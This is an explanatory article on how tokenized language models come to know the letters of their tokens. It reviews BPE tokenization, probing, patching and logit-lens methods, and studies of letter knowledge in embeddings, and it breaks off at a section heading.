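# How language models know the spelling and characters of their tokens

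## What does a language model receive in place of letters?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text without handling its letters. Before text reaches the model, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Most models can still spell a word, name its first letter and keep a paragraph within a given line width, although they often miscount the letters in a word. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have tried to find out how models come to know about letters they never receive, and why they sometimes fail to use that knowledge.

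The standard example is "strawberry". When no space comes before the word, GPT-4's tokenizer cuts it into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives the numbers 496, 675 and 15717, as the blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) reports. Small changes in the surrounding text change the cut. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, list what the same tokenizer does with variants of the word, among them these:

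| Text | GPT-4's tokens |
|---|---|
| "strawberry" | "str", "aw", "berry" |
| "Strawberry" | "Str", "aw", "berry" |
| " strawberry" (space before) | " strawberry" |
| " Strawberry" (space before) | " Strawberry" |
| "STRAWBERRY" | "ST", "RAW", "B", "ERRY" |
| "(strawberry" | "(str", "aw", "berry" |
| "'strawberry" | "'s", "tr", "aw", "berry" |

In running text a word nearly always follows a space, so the model usually receives "strawberry" as a single number, and the famous split into three tokens is less common. "STRAWBERRY" in capitals shares no token with "strawberry". Other words vary in the same way. Rabe and colleagues counted eleven entries in GPT-4's vocabulary that contain "apple", including " apple", "APPLE", " pineapple" and " AppleWebKit", and a model has to learn the spelling of each entry separately.

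Vocabularies differ between models. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* lists different tokenizers for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The essay *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* shows that when a user asks GPT-4o how many R's are in strawberry, the model receives only eight numbers, including 460 for " R" and 101830 for " strawberry". The question becomes how many times 460 occurs in 101830, and the correct answer, three, can't be calculated from those two numbers.

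### How a vocabulary comes about

Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026) still calls the dominant technique. BPE began as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that a translation system with a limited vocabulary could handle words outside its dictionary. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring units in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats. Each of these steps is a merge rule. The designer has to choose only the number of merges.

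One of their toy dictionaries has four words: "low" (occurring 5 times), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). Each word ends in a marker, written here as a dot. The pair "e" and "s" occurs six times in "newest" and three times in "widest", nine in all, which no other pair exceeds (two pairs tie with it, and their program takes the one it met first). Ten merges run as follows:

| Merge | Units joined | New unit | Occurrences |
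|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | es | 9 |
| 2 | es + t | est | 9 |
| 3 | est + · | est· | 9 |
| 4 | l + o | lo | 7 |
| 5 | lo + w | low | 7 |
| 6 | n + e | ne | 6 |
| 7 | ne + w | new | 6 |
| 8 | new + est· | newest· | 6 |
| 9 | low + · | low· | 5 |
| 10 | w + i | wi | 3 |

The tokenizer splits a new word into characters, then applies the merge rules in the order it learned them. For "lowest", which is not in the dictionary, merges 1 to 3 build "est·" and merges 4 and 5 build "low". No further rule applies, so the result is "low" followed by "est·".

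We can number the vocabulary by giving the toy text's eleven distinct characters, counting the marker, the numbers 1 to 11 in order of appearance, and the merged units 12 to 21. "Newest" becomes the single number 19, and "widest" becomes 21, 11, 14. Both words end in "est", and the tokenizer's merge rules show this, since merge 8 built entry 19 out of entry 14. But the model doesn't receive the merge rules. It gets 19 for "newest" and a sequence ending in 14 for "widest", and the number 19 doesn't show that entry 19 contains entry 14.

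Unlike the toy, real tokenizers commonly start from bytes, the units in which computers store text (one byte for each unaccented English letter), and continue for tens of thousands of merges. They also cut the text into word-like pieces beforehand, so that no token spans two words. By convention, the space between two words is attached to the second word, as *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains, so " strawberry" with its space can be a vocabulary entry. The cutting rules vary by company. According to *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o's rule lets a punctuation mark attach to the front of a word, whereas a reconstruction of Claude's rule allows only a space there. GPT-4's entry "(str" fits the more permissive rule. A token covers about four bytes on average, according to OpenAI's *tiktoken* documentation.

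A space that a human reader would hardly notice can therefore greatly change a model's prediction. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the model assigned a probability of 0.98 to " one" as the next token. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the space became its own token. The model then had to produce "one" without a leading space, which is a different vocabulary entry, and the probability fell to 5 in 10 million.

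Some models read text one byte at a time, so they receive the letters directly. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which announces a method for converting existing models to read bytes, reports that byte-level models have not yet become a practical alternative. The discussion below covers models that read tokens.

### From a number to a prediction

The model first looks up each token in a table. The table has one row for each vocabulary entry, and each row is a list of numbers, or vector, called the token's embedding. In the largest model that Rabe and colleagues trained, the vocabulary had about 100,000 entries and each embedding had 1,536 numbers, so the table held about 154 million of the model's 918 million adjustable parameters. The token number only selects the row. The programmer Simon Willison shows that in GPT-2, "The" has the number 464 and " the" has 262. The difference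 between these numbers has no significance, and the two entries have separate embeddings. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives another example of separate embeddings, "February" and " February".

The embedding then enters the residual stream. This is a running vector, one for each token position, which every layer of the network reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. If x is the vector at some position when it reaches the layer, the update that the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives is, in simplified notation:

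x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The first line describes the attention heads. A head compares the current position with itself and with earlier positions, gives each a weight, and adds the weighted mixture of their information to the current vector. Attention therefore also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out. The second line describes the MLP, a feed-forward block that transforms the vector at each position separately. Because both parts add to the vector instead of overwriting it, the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers added.

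After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for each vocabulary entry. It then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token, so the output is also a token. When a model writes "s, t, r", it outputs the tokens for those single letters, each of which has a number and an embedding like any other token.

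When "strawberry" is split into several tokens, the MLP at the position of "berry" has no access to "str" unless an attention head has already copied information from it. To count the r's, the network must bring the count for "str" (one) and the count for "berry" (two) into the same vector, then combine them. When the word is a single token, the network doesn't need to gather information from other pieces, but the whole spelling has to be recoverable from one row of the embedding table and what the layers can compute from it.

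A row of the table typically starts out as random numbers, which training adjusts to make the model better at predicting the next token. Nothing in the input ties token 15717 to the letters b, e, r, r, y. If someone changed entry 15717 in the vocabulary list from "berry" to "qopzk" after the tokenizer had converted the entire training text, training would still produce exactly the same model, because it uses only the token numbers. If the trained model can spell the token, it must have learned the spelling from the other tokens that appear around it in the text. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) reviews several studies that found traces of characters inside models that had never received them.

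### What there is to know about a token's letters

"Knowing the spelling" of a token includes knowing which letters it contains, where each letter appears, how many times each occurs, and how long the token is. The token "berry" contains the letters b, e, r and y, has r in third and fourth place, so that r occurs twice, and is five characters long. A model may have some of this knowledge without the rest.

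Knowing the letter at each position in a word is enough to work out which letters it contains, how many times each appears, and how long the word is. Those three facts are not always enough to work out the positions, since "act" and "cat" share all three and differ only in order. "Berry" and the misspelling "bery" contain the same set of letters but differ in count and length. A model can know a word's length without knowing any of its letters, and length is all it needs to judge whether the word will fit on a line.

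Different questions about a word require different information about its tokens. To count the r's in "strawberry", split into "str", "aw" and "berry", a model working token by token would need only the number of r's in each token (1 + 0 + 2). To name the eighth letter, it would need the lengths of "str" and "aw", which add up to five, and the third letter of "berry".

A token of ten characters is far more likely to contain an e than a token of three, so a test of whether a model's vectors encode "contains e" can give a good result merely because they encode length. Sato and Sasano controlled for this by matching the distribution of lengths between tokens with the letter and tokens without it, which earlier work had not done.

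### Three ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's internal vectors. To test for the property "contains the letter r", the researcher labels the embeddings of several thousand tokens yes or no, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the two labels are equally common, guessing would be right about 50% of the time. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and compares it with a threshold. If it does well, the information is what *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) calls "linearly accessible". A probe can also be a small MLP, which picks up less direct encodings.

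A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researcher trained the probe, and it may rely on a pattern in the vector that no later layer reads. Removing that pattern would then leave the model's answers unchanged. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists this problem among the main limitations of probing. It matters for letters in particular, because a probe may be able to recover the r's in a word from the vectors of a model that miscounts them.

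Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its internal vectors. Researchers run two prompts that are identical except that one asks for the first letter of "cat" and the other for the first letter of "dog", and they store the internal vectors from both runs. They then run the "dog" prompt again, replacing the vector at one chosen layer and position with the vector from the "cat" run. If the answer shifts from d towards c, the output depends on something in that vector. A common measure is the share of the gap between the two original runs that the replacement closes, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete switch. The vector for "cat" carries much more than a first letter, so what the experiment can isolate depends on the choice of prompts. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that results also depend on the measure and on how much of the network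 researchers replace.

The logit lens needs no training and no second prompt. It applies the model's final rescaling and output matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This ranks the vocabulary entries by how strongly the model would favour each one if it stopped there. In spelling experiments, the ranking can show at what depth the correct letter moves to the top. The technique first appeared in a blog post, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). It can miss information, because a fact such as "five characters long" need not raise the score of any particular token, and an early layer may hold information in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a variant called the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer to reduce this mismatch.

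## Can the letters of a token be read from its embedding?

A token's letters and its embedding are both the same in every sentence, so the embedding is the obvious first place to look for its spelling. Since 2021, several groups have trained probes on embeddings alone and recovered part of the spelling. The probes are good at judging whether a token contains a given letter and fairly good at naming its first letter, but much worse at later letters and whole spellings.

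Each token has a different embedding, so a large enough probe can memorise the spelling of every training token, even if the embeddings are random numbers. All these experiments therefore have to test the probe on tokens it wasn't trained on. Only success on those tokens shows that the embeddings follow some pattern connected with spelling.

### Spelling whole tokens

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a small network to spell out a token letter by letter from its embedding, without changing the embedding itself. For "cats", the network predicts c from the embedding, then a from the embedding and the c, and so on. They trained it on 32,000 vocabulary entries, tested it on 1,000 others, and averaged the results over ten such splits.

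The decoder spelled 31.8% of the test tokens exactly from the embeddings of RoBERTa-Large, a model that learns by filling in missing words, and 32.9% from those of GPT-2 Medium. When given random vectors instead of embeddings, it spelled none correctly.

Related words could account for some of this success. The embeddings of "dog" and "dogs" are probably close together, so a decoder that has learned to spell "dog" might get "dogs" right from that similarity alone. Itzhak and Levy therefore repeated the experiment with two filters. The first removed from the training data the 20 tokens whose embeddings were most similar to each test token's, as measured by the angle between the vectors. The second also removed every token that shared a lemma, or dictionary form, with a test token, so if "diving" was in the test, "diver" could not be in the training data. The table gives the percentage of test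 tokens that the decoder spelled exactly.

| Model | No filter | Similar tokens removed | Shared lemmas also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 27.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 31.8 | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 32.9 | 17.9 | 16.5 |
| AraBERT-Large (Arabic) | 40.9 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

The filters roughly halve the scores, so related words account for much of the commonly quoted result, a third of the vocabulary. About a sixth is a fairer figure for the English models.

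The decoder spelled many of the remaining tokens partly right. With the stricter filter, it turned "Reed" into "Redd", "Stab" into "Stamb" and "prolific" into "promistic", though it also turned "CLOSE" into "DEFIC". On a 0-to-100 score for overlap in short letter sequences, GPT-2 scored 35.2 under this filter, compared with 7.0 for random vectors. The decoder did much better on short tokens. Without a filter, it could spell most tokens of two to four characters, but once similar tokens were removed, it spelled hardly any tokens of six or more characters exactly right.

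A low score might also mean that the decoder missed spelling information the embedding contains. Itzhak and Levy tested the decoder on CharacterBERT, a model that computes each word's embedding from the word's characters. It spelled only 12.9% of whole words with the filters on, against 9.9% for RoBERTa-Base under the stricter filter. Since CharacterBERT's embeddings are built from the letters, the decoder must be missing information that is there. But when Itzhak and Levy trained a set of embeddings specifically to hold spellings, a new decoder spelled 93.5% of unseen tokens from them. How much the decoder recovers therefore depends on how an embedding encodes the letters, and the scores in the table are best taken as lower bounds on the spelling information in the embeddings.

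### One question per letter

An easier test is to predict only which letters a token contains. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained 26 small MLPs as yes-or-no probes, one for each letter. For each probe, they picked equal numbers of tokens with and without the letter, used about 80% for training and the rest for testing, and kept all tokens with the same lemma on the same side of the split. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and guessing scores about 50.

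GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had the highest reported score, 93.70. Random vectors, the first baseline, scored 48.36. The second baseline, GloVe, is an older collection of word vectors based on which words tend to occur near each other. It scored 67.57, so its vectors contain some information about letters even though GloVe has no layers and does not split words into pieces.

Larger models generally did better. The 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 scored 84.25, almost ten points below GPT-J, although the two cut English text into the same tokens. But GPT-J was also trained on different text and has embeddings more than five times as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. RoBERTa-Base and BERT are nearly the same size, with 125 million and about 110 million parameters, but RoBERTa-Base scored 86.41 and BERT scored 78.50. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that differences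 between the tokenizers explain part of that gap.

To test other alphabets, they turned to Multilingual BART, a model with a single vocabulary for many languages:

| Script | Embeddings | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic | 81.37 | 45.71 |
| Latin | 80.95 | 39.13 |
| Devanagari (used for Hindi) | 78.61 | 50.78 |
| Arabic | 76.37 | 51.88 |

The scores are similar across the four scripts, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to English spelling. However, the test was less strict than the English one because Kaushal and Mahowald could not keep words with the same lemma together in this vocabulary. The Arabic score also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points.

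A letter's position in the token mattered surprisingly little. GPT-J's probes, which only had to detect a letter and not locate it, found 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters, and they stayed above chance for letters in tenth place or later. Kaushal and Mahowald also found no advantage for frequent tokens. If anything, rare tokens were slightly easier. Itzhak and Levy's decoder, by contrast, spelled frequent tokens better, but frequent tokens also tend to be short, and Itzhak and Levy could not separate the effects of frequency and length.

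### The correction for token length

Sato and Sasano found two problems with these scores. One is the effect of token length described earlier, which can occur even when there are equal numbers of yes and no cases. They measured this effect by running the test with and without matched token lengths.

| Model | 2022 score (F1) | 2026, lengths unmatched (accuracy, %) | 2026, lengths matched (accuracy, %) |
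|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
| BERT (uncased) | 77.5 | 69.1 | 67.1 |

Matching the lengths lowers GPT-J's score from 88.0% to 84.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so length accounts for 4 of the model's 38 points above chance. The order of the three models stays the same, and the main finding of 2022 still holds.

The first two columns of scores in the table also differ by five to eight points. Neither test controlled for length, so length can't explain this gap. Part of it may come from the different measures. Another explanation, from Sato and Sasano, is that the 2022 scores for these three models are for the letter z alone, although Kaushal and Mahowald present them as averages over all 26 letters.

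Kaushal and Mahowald's own text supports this. They report that the hardest letters for GPT-J were u, a, o and e, with scores between 83 and 86, and that the easiest were rare letters such as q and z, with scores over 93. If four letters score at most 86, the other 22 must average at least 95.1 for the overall average to be 93.7. It would be odd to describe the easiest letters as "over 93" if the other 22 averaged that much. Sato and Sasano don't discuss the GloVe baseline or the results for other scripts, so it is unclear whether those numbers have the same problem.

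Longer tokens remain harder even after the correction. Sato and Sasano trained a small model, a version of nanoGPT, and grouped its test tokens by length. With equal numbers of yes and no cases in each group, the probes were right in 80.4% of cases for tokens with up to three letters, 66.7% for those with five and 62.3% for those with seven or more. The last group makes up 42.7% of the vocabulary they tested. In this small model, the embeddings of a large share of tokens therefore contain only a little information about which letters are in the token.

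### Letters in their places

Spelling a token also requires knowing the order of its letters. Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, trained MLPs to predict the letter at a given position from the token's embedding. For LLaMA2-7B, accuracy was 51.39% for positions counted from the front of the token and 41.93% for positions counted from the back. For Word2Vec, an older set of word vectors similar to GloVe, it was 21.48% and 18.93%. They concluded that language models don't know which letter is at which position. That seems too strong, since accuracy was much higher for LLaMA2-7B than for Word2Vec, but the knowledge is clearly incomplete.

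They also tested whether an embedding shows that one string is part of another, such as "ord" in "word", and every model scored above 97%. This is less impressive than it looks, because Word2Vec scored 99.68% and a probe that always answered no would probably come close. The test used all possible pairs of strings, and nearly all of them are not matches. Kaushal and Mahowald had run a harder version with GPT-J, in which half the pairs were matches and each wrong string was as long as the right one. GPT-J's embeddings scored 86.56, and random vectors scored 70.03.

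In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) trained a separate MLP for each of the first five letter positions to predict which of the 26 letters was there. They used tokens that begin a word and consist of at least five letters, all lowercase, which left between 6,130 and 47,833 tokens per model. They trained on 90% of the tokens and tested on the other 10%, repeating this until every token had been tested once.

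For three of the four models, LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the probe named the first letter correctly for more than 80% of the tokens, and accuracy fell with each further position. For the fourth, Amber-6.7B, accuracy was much lower even for the first letter. Amber has the smallest vocabulary and so supplied the fewest training tokens, but Hiraoka and Inui doubt that this is the reason, because equally few tokens were enough for probes on Amber's later layers. This argument is not conclusive, because the letters may be easier to read in those layers, and Itzhak and Levy had found that their decoder improved with more training tokens.

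Hiraoka and Inui split the tokens at random, so related words could end up in both the training and test sets. Most forms of an English word start with the same letter, so training a probe on the embedding of "walked" helps it predict the first letter of "walking". With Itzhak and Levy's filters, the 80% might well have been lower. The decline across positions is harder to explain this way, since "walked" and "walking" also share their second, third and fourth letters.

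LLaMA3-8B correctly spells 94.41% of the same tokens when prompted for their letters, even though Hiraoka and Inui's heading for this experiment is "Embeddings do not Know Characters". Later layers can identify a token only from its embedding, but if they have learned which letters belong to each token, the embedding doesn't need to contain the spelling.

### Do linear probes work?

The probes described so far were all non-linear. A linear probe is a stricter test of how directly an embedding encodes its token's letters, and it is closer to what a later layer can do in one step. Published results from linear probes disagree.

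In the blog post *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, Watkins and Bloom repeated the test for the presence of each letter with 26 linear probes on GPT-J. Even without careful tuning, their F1 scores were close to those of Kaushal and Mahowald's MLPs. Hiraoka and Inui, however, mention in a footnote that they used MLPs because a linear classifier could not extract letters from the embeddings. They give no scores for the linear classifier.

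MW and JB tested their GPT-J probes on all 46,893 tokens that consist of letters, including those they had trained on, which weakens their evidence. They acknowledge that the probes may have overfitted. Each linear probe has 4,096 weights and a threshold, which is generally enough to fit any yes-or-no labels for up to 4,097 vectors, so a probe for a rare letter could memorise many of the tokens that contain it. The linear probes may have done this, since they beat the MLPs on j, q, x and z, the four rarest letters, although an MLP should be able to do anything a linear probe can. For a letter like e, which occurs in many thousands of tokens, memorisation can explain only a small part of a high score.

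The two groups also gave their probes different tasks. If an embedding were the sum of one vector for each letter in the token, plus a remainder for its meaning, a linear probe could detect every letter. But the letter part would be identical for "act" and "cat", so no probe could recover the order from that part. To give the letters at five positions, the embedding needs to distinguish 26 × 5 = 130 combinations of letter and position, not just 26 letters. An embedding may well encode the 26 letters linearly but the 130 combinations only partly or nonlinearly.

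This explanation works less well for the first letter. It is also a letter at a given position, but in GPT-J, linear probes for it scored even higher than probes for whether a token contains a given letter. Another possible explanation is that GPT-J, which dates from 2021, differs from the newer models that Hiraoka and Inui tested.

Newer evidence makes this unlikely. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They placed each word in a sentence that doesn't mention its spelling, such as one stating that the word "cat" appears in it, and read the vectors for the word's tokens at the embedding and at eleven later depths. No word appeared in both the probes' training and test data.

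The baseline for the probes was the best guess from a word's length and its letters in no particular order. This is demanding, because someone who knows that a word contains a, c and t can already guess its first letter fairly often. On average, the baseline was right for about 46% of the words. At the best depth, the linear probe beat it by 51 percentage points, and between 53% and 56% of that margin was already present at the embedding. These figures imply that a linear probe on the embeddings alone identifies the first letter of roughly 73% of the words, averaged over the models. The same calculation gives about 78% for the last letter.

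These are percentages of words, many of which consist of several tokens. The prompts put each word in quotation marks with no space before it, which makes the word more likely to be split. A test word can therefore share a token with a training word, such as the ending "ing", and the probe may have learned only that this token ends in g, which doesn't help it with other tokens. Acharya and colleagues point out that this could inflate the result for the last letter in particular. Splitting the data so that no token appears in both the training and test sets would remove the problem. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this for linear probes that count letters within a token.

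Across the 16 models, which span a more than twentyfold range of parameter counts, linear probes did not reliably read more at a word's own tokens as model size increased. For the first letter, the correlation with size was slightly negative (−0.16). GPT-J's lead over GPT-2 may therefore come from a benefit of size that levels off below the sizes of most current models, or from another difference between the two.

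So the claim in Hiraoka and Inui's footnote is probably too broad for the first letter, and a difference between GPT-J and newer models is not a good explanation for their result. The way they trained their linear classifier may have contributed to it. Acharya and colleagues, for example, put all entries of the vectors on a common scale before fitting their probes, which can make a big difference to a linear classifier.

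For the second to fifth letters, the difference in task remains a plausible explanation. MW and JB mention linear probes for second and third letters in GPT-J, but say only that they worked "with varying degrees of success". Token length is another property that a linear probe may miss. Acharya and colleagues' linear probes barely beat the baseline at predicting a word's length from its tokens, at about 37%, while Hiraoka and Okazaki's MLP reached an F1 score of 75 for the length of LLaMA2-7B's tokens. But the MLP was trained on most of the model's vocabulary and each linear probe on a few hundred words, so the gap may be due as much to the amount of training data as to the type of probe. Settling the matter would require training both types of probe on the same tokens, one letter position at a time, and testing them on unrelated tokens.

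## How does a model learn spellings it is never shown?

PaLM, a Google language model that reads tokens, can spell almost any English word. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) gave it 20 words written out letter by letter and then asked it to spell others. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, spelled about 99% of them correctly, whether common or rare. Liu and colleagues called this the "spelling miracle" because the model has to infer a token's spelling from where the token occurs in text, and they said it was unclear where in training the knowledge comes from.

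### Four possible sources

The most obvious source is text that spells words out. If a web page has "t h e" close to "the", a model can learn the connection like any other association. Other text reveals only part of a spelling. If "this" often appears shortly after "the" in alphabetical lists, it probably begins with "th", and its third letter is e or later. The blog post *The “spelling miracle”* (2023) gives this example and adds that song lyrics and poems offer clues to word endings, though a rhyme between "beat" and "complete" would suggest the wrong letters.

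A model can also infer some letters from grammar. Kaushal and Mahowald point out that about 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, because so many end in "-ly". A model that has learned from context that a token is an adverb can therefore guess that it contains a y. Similarly, plural nouns tend to contain an s.

A word's meaning can also be a clue to its letters. Many English words that begin with "fl", such as "fly", "flutter" and "flicker", have to do with movement. For most words, though, meaning doesn't help a model much. As the blog post argues, a model may learn that "Phoenix" is an American city and a bird that rose from the ashes, but neither fact suggests how to spell it.

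Finally, a tokenizer splits the same word differently in different places, as with the variants of "strawberry", and misspellings add more splits. Without a space in front, GPT-J's tokenizer splits "dictionary" into "d" and "ictionary", but "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". A model predicts text better if it treats such variants as one word. It could learn each match separately, but Kaushal and Mahowald argue that learning the letters is a more general solution, since it also covers splits the model has never seen. They estimate that in a sixth of GPT-J's training text, a long, common word is split in more than 200 different ways, mostly because of misspellings and other variants. The blog post objects that this explains why spelling would be useful to a model, but not how the model learns it during training.

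### The first tests

To test how well grammar predicts spelling, Kaushal and Mahowald trained their letter probes on only a token's part of speech and whether it was a name, instead of on embeddings. With labels from spaCy, a standard language-processing tool, the probes had an average F1 score of 52.3, compared with 49.7 for randomly assigned labels. With labels from a tagger they had trained on GPT-J's embeddings, the average was 61.2. The letters s (66.8) and y (64.9) scored highest, as one would expect from English endings, while q scored only 53.5.

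The score of 61.2 may overstate the role of grammar, because the tagger computed a probability for each label from the embedding, and those probabilities may carry other information about the token. But the score is still far below what probes achieve on the embeddings themselves, so grammar can account for only a small part of what the model knows about spelling.

Kaushal and Mahowald also looked for signs that models learn from explicit spellings. A model should be most accurate on first letters if its main source is alphabetical lists, and on frequent tokens if its main source is spelled-out words. As described above, GPT-J showed neither pattern. This is only weak evidence against explicit spellings, because alphabetical lists also sort words by their second and third letters, and people have more reason to spell out a rare word than a common one.

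To test the effect of varied splits, they trained simple word vectors to predict a word from its neighbours, using 1.1 billion characters of text. They split most words into their usual GPT-J tokens and the rest randomly into two valid tokens, so "schematics" could become "schema" and "tics" instead of "sche", "mat" and "ics".

| How the text was split | F1 of letter probes |
|---|---|
| Whole words | 60.55 |
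| GPT-J's tokenizer | 63.23 |
| 5% of words split at random | 66.00 |
| 10% | 65.64 |
| 20% | 64.23 |
| 50% | 62.33 |

A little extra variety raised the score by just under three points, but too much lowered it, probably because each token then occurred less often in a fairly small text. This supports the idea, but these vectors come from a much simpler method than a language model.

### Training on scrambled text

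Sato and Sasano trained a language model, nanoGPT, on about 13 billion tokens of web text, and then trained it again on two altered versions of that text. The model has the same number of layers and embedding length as the smallest GPT-2. In one version of the text, every word has a fixed random replacement, so "she" becomes "wij" wherever it occurs. The sentences keep their structure, but a word's letters are no longer related to its meaning or grammar. In the other version, every letter changes at random each time, so "she" may be "xwe" in one place and "dmj" in another.

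They trained embeddings on each text twice, once with BPE tokens and once with whole words as tokens. The table gives the accuracy of letter probes on these embeddings. Token lengths are matched as before, so guessing gives 50%.

| Tokens | Original text (%) | Fixed random words (%) | Scrambled letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 66.7 | 53.8 | 58.2 |
| Whole words | 61.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

When tokens are whole words, replacing each word with a fixed random one brings accuracy down to chance. In that setting, all of the model's letter knowledge must have come from a connection between a word's letters and how people use the word. Sato and Sasano attribute the drop to the link between form and meaning, but the replacement also destroys explicit spellings. If the original text contained "c h e e s e", the altered text has unrelated strings for "cheese" and for each single letter. The 11-point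 drop therefore reflects the combined loss of information from meaning, grammar and spelled-out words.

The 58.2% for scrambled letters is more surprising. That text keeps only the word lengths of English, and Sato and Sasano had expected about 50%. Since whole-word tokens do give 50%, the extra information must come from the tokenizer.

Oddly, BPE does better on scrambled letters than on fixed random words, and Sato and Sasano don't explain why. One likely reason is that BPE can learn a common random word such as "wij" as a single token but has to split most scrambled words, which gives the tokenizer many more chances to leave traces.

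### How merge rules leak letters

Sato and Sasano illustrate the leak with the string "abcd" after a space. The tokenizer has rules for joining b with c and c with d, but only one can apply because both use the c, so the split depends on which rule comes first. In the table, an underscore stands for the space.

| Step | b + c comes first | c + d comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Single characters | _, a, b, c, d | _, a, b, c, d |
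| Join the space and a | _a, b, c, d | _a, b, c, d |
| Apply the earlier of the two rules | _a, bc, d | _a, b, cd |
| Apply the next rule that fits | _a, bcd | _ab, cd |

In the first order, b + c is the second rule, after the one that joins a space and an a. When b is followed by c inside a word, the tokenizer joins them before either letter can join anything else. A token that ends in b therefore never comes directly before one that begins with c.

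In scrambled text, c follows b as often as any other letter does. In the token sequence, though, a token that ends in b is never followed by one that starts with c. A model has to account for this gap to predict the next token well, and it can do so if the embeddings of all tokens that end in b share a component. A probe can then interpret that component as "contains b". In real vocabularies, most merge rules come later in the list, so the gaps are only partial, but they can be learned in the same way. Sato and Sasano found that letter pairs with late merge rules were split across a token boundary more often.

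To isolate the effect, they built a tokenizer whose vocabulary contains every string of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a leading space (36,556 entries). They shuffled the merge rules so that their order had no connection with any text. The embeddings of a nanoGPT model trained on scrambled text gave an accuracy of 62.4%. They then replaced each training token with a random one of the same length, keeping the leading spaces, which broke the connection between neighbouring tokens. Accuracy fell to 50.1%.

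The results by position fit the explanation. Among tokens with a leading space, accuracy was 49.8% for first letters, 54.4% for second letters and 90.6% for third letters. This tokenizer always begins by joining the space to the next letter, whichever letter that is, so the first letter has no influence on the split. The third letter is next to the boundary, where the competing rules determine the split.

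### Spelling patterns, meaning and grammar

English restricts which letters can follow each other. "Ck" rarely begins a word, for example, and "tch" tends to follow a short vowel, so a token inside a word gives some information about its neighbours. To test this without merge rules, Sato and Sasano cut ordinary web text into pieces of three letters, so that " enterprise" became " ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". They compared the result with BPE on tokens of up to three letters.

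| Tokens | At the start of a word (%) | Later in a word (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-letter pieces | 50.1 | 80.3 |
| BPE | 75.3 | 86.2 |

They credit spelling patterns with the 30-point difference between the two positions in the first row, and merge rules with the 25-point difference between the two tokenizers at the start of a word. Both explanations are open to question. Many three-letter pieces at the start of a word are whole words, such as " the" or " dog", and whole-word tokens gave 61.2% in the earlier experiment, so it is hard to see why these pieces would score no better than chance. Spelling patterns should also work in both directions, since the beginning of a word limits what can follow. BPE picks its short tokens by frequency, so they are more likely to be whole words or meaningful prefixes, which may explain part of its lead.

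The baseline for the remaining tests is the model with whole-word tokens, where merge rules and neighbouring pieces of the same word can't affect the result. To test the role of meaning, Sato and Sasano grouped the words for each probe by the letter just before the one in question. All words with "sl", for example, went either into the training data for the l probe or into its test data. This lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 57.3%, and grouping by the following letter lowered it to 57.8%. They attribute the drop to shared meaning among words such as "slip", "slide" and "slope". But the grouping also keeps related forms such as "slide" and "sliding" in the same set, so the drop isn't due to sound and meaning alone.

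To test the role of grammar, they removed endings such as "-s" and "-ed" from the training text, which gave 58.2%. Removing endings such as "-ly" and "-tion" as well gave 57.3%. However, they describe these models as trained with a BPE tokenizer. If so, the drops should be measured from 66.7% rather than 61.2%, which makes them 8.5 and 9.4 points instead of 3.0 and 3.9.

In the reported figures, no single change removes much more than a third of the 11 points above chance. The sources of spelling knowledge probably overlap, and the tests don't show how much each one contributes.

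### Does the knowledge arrive early or late?

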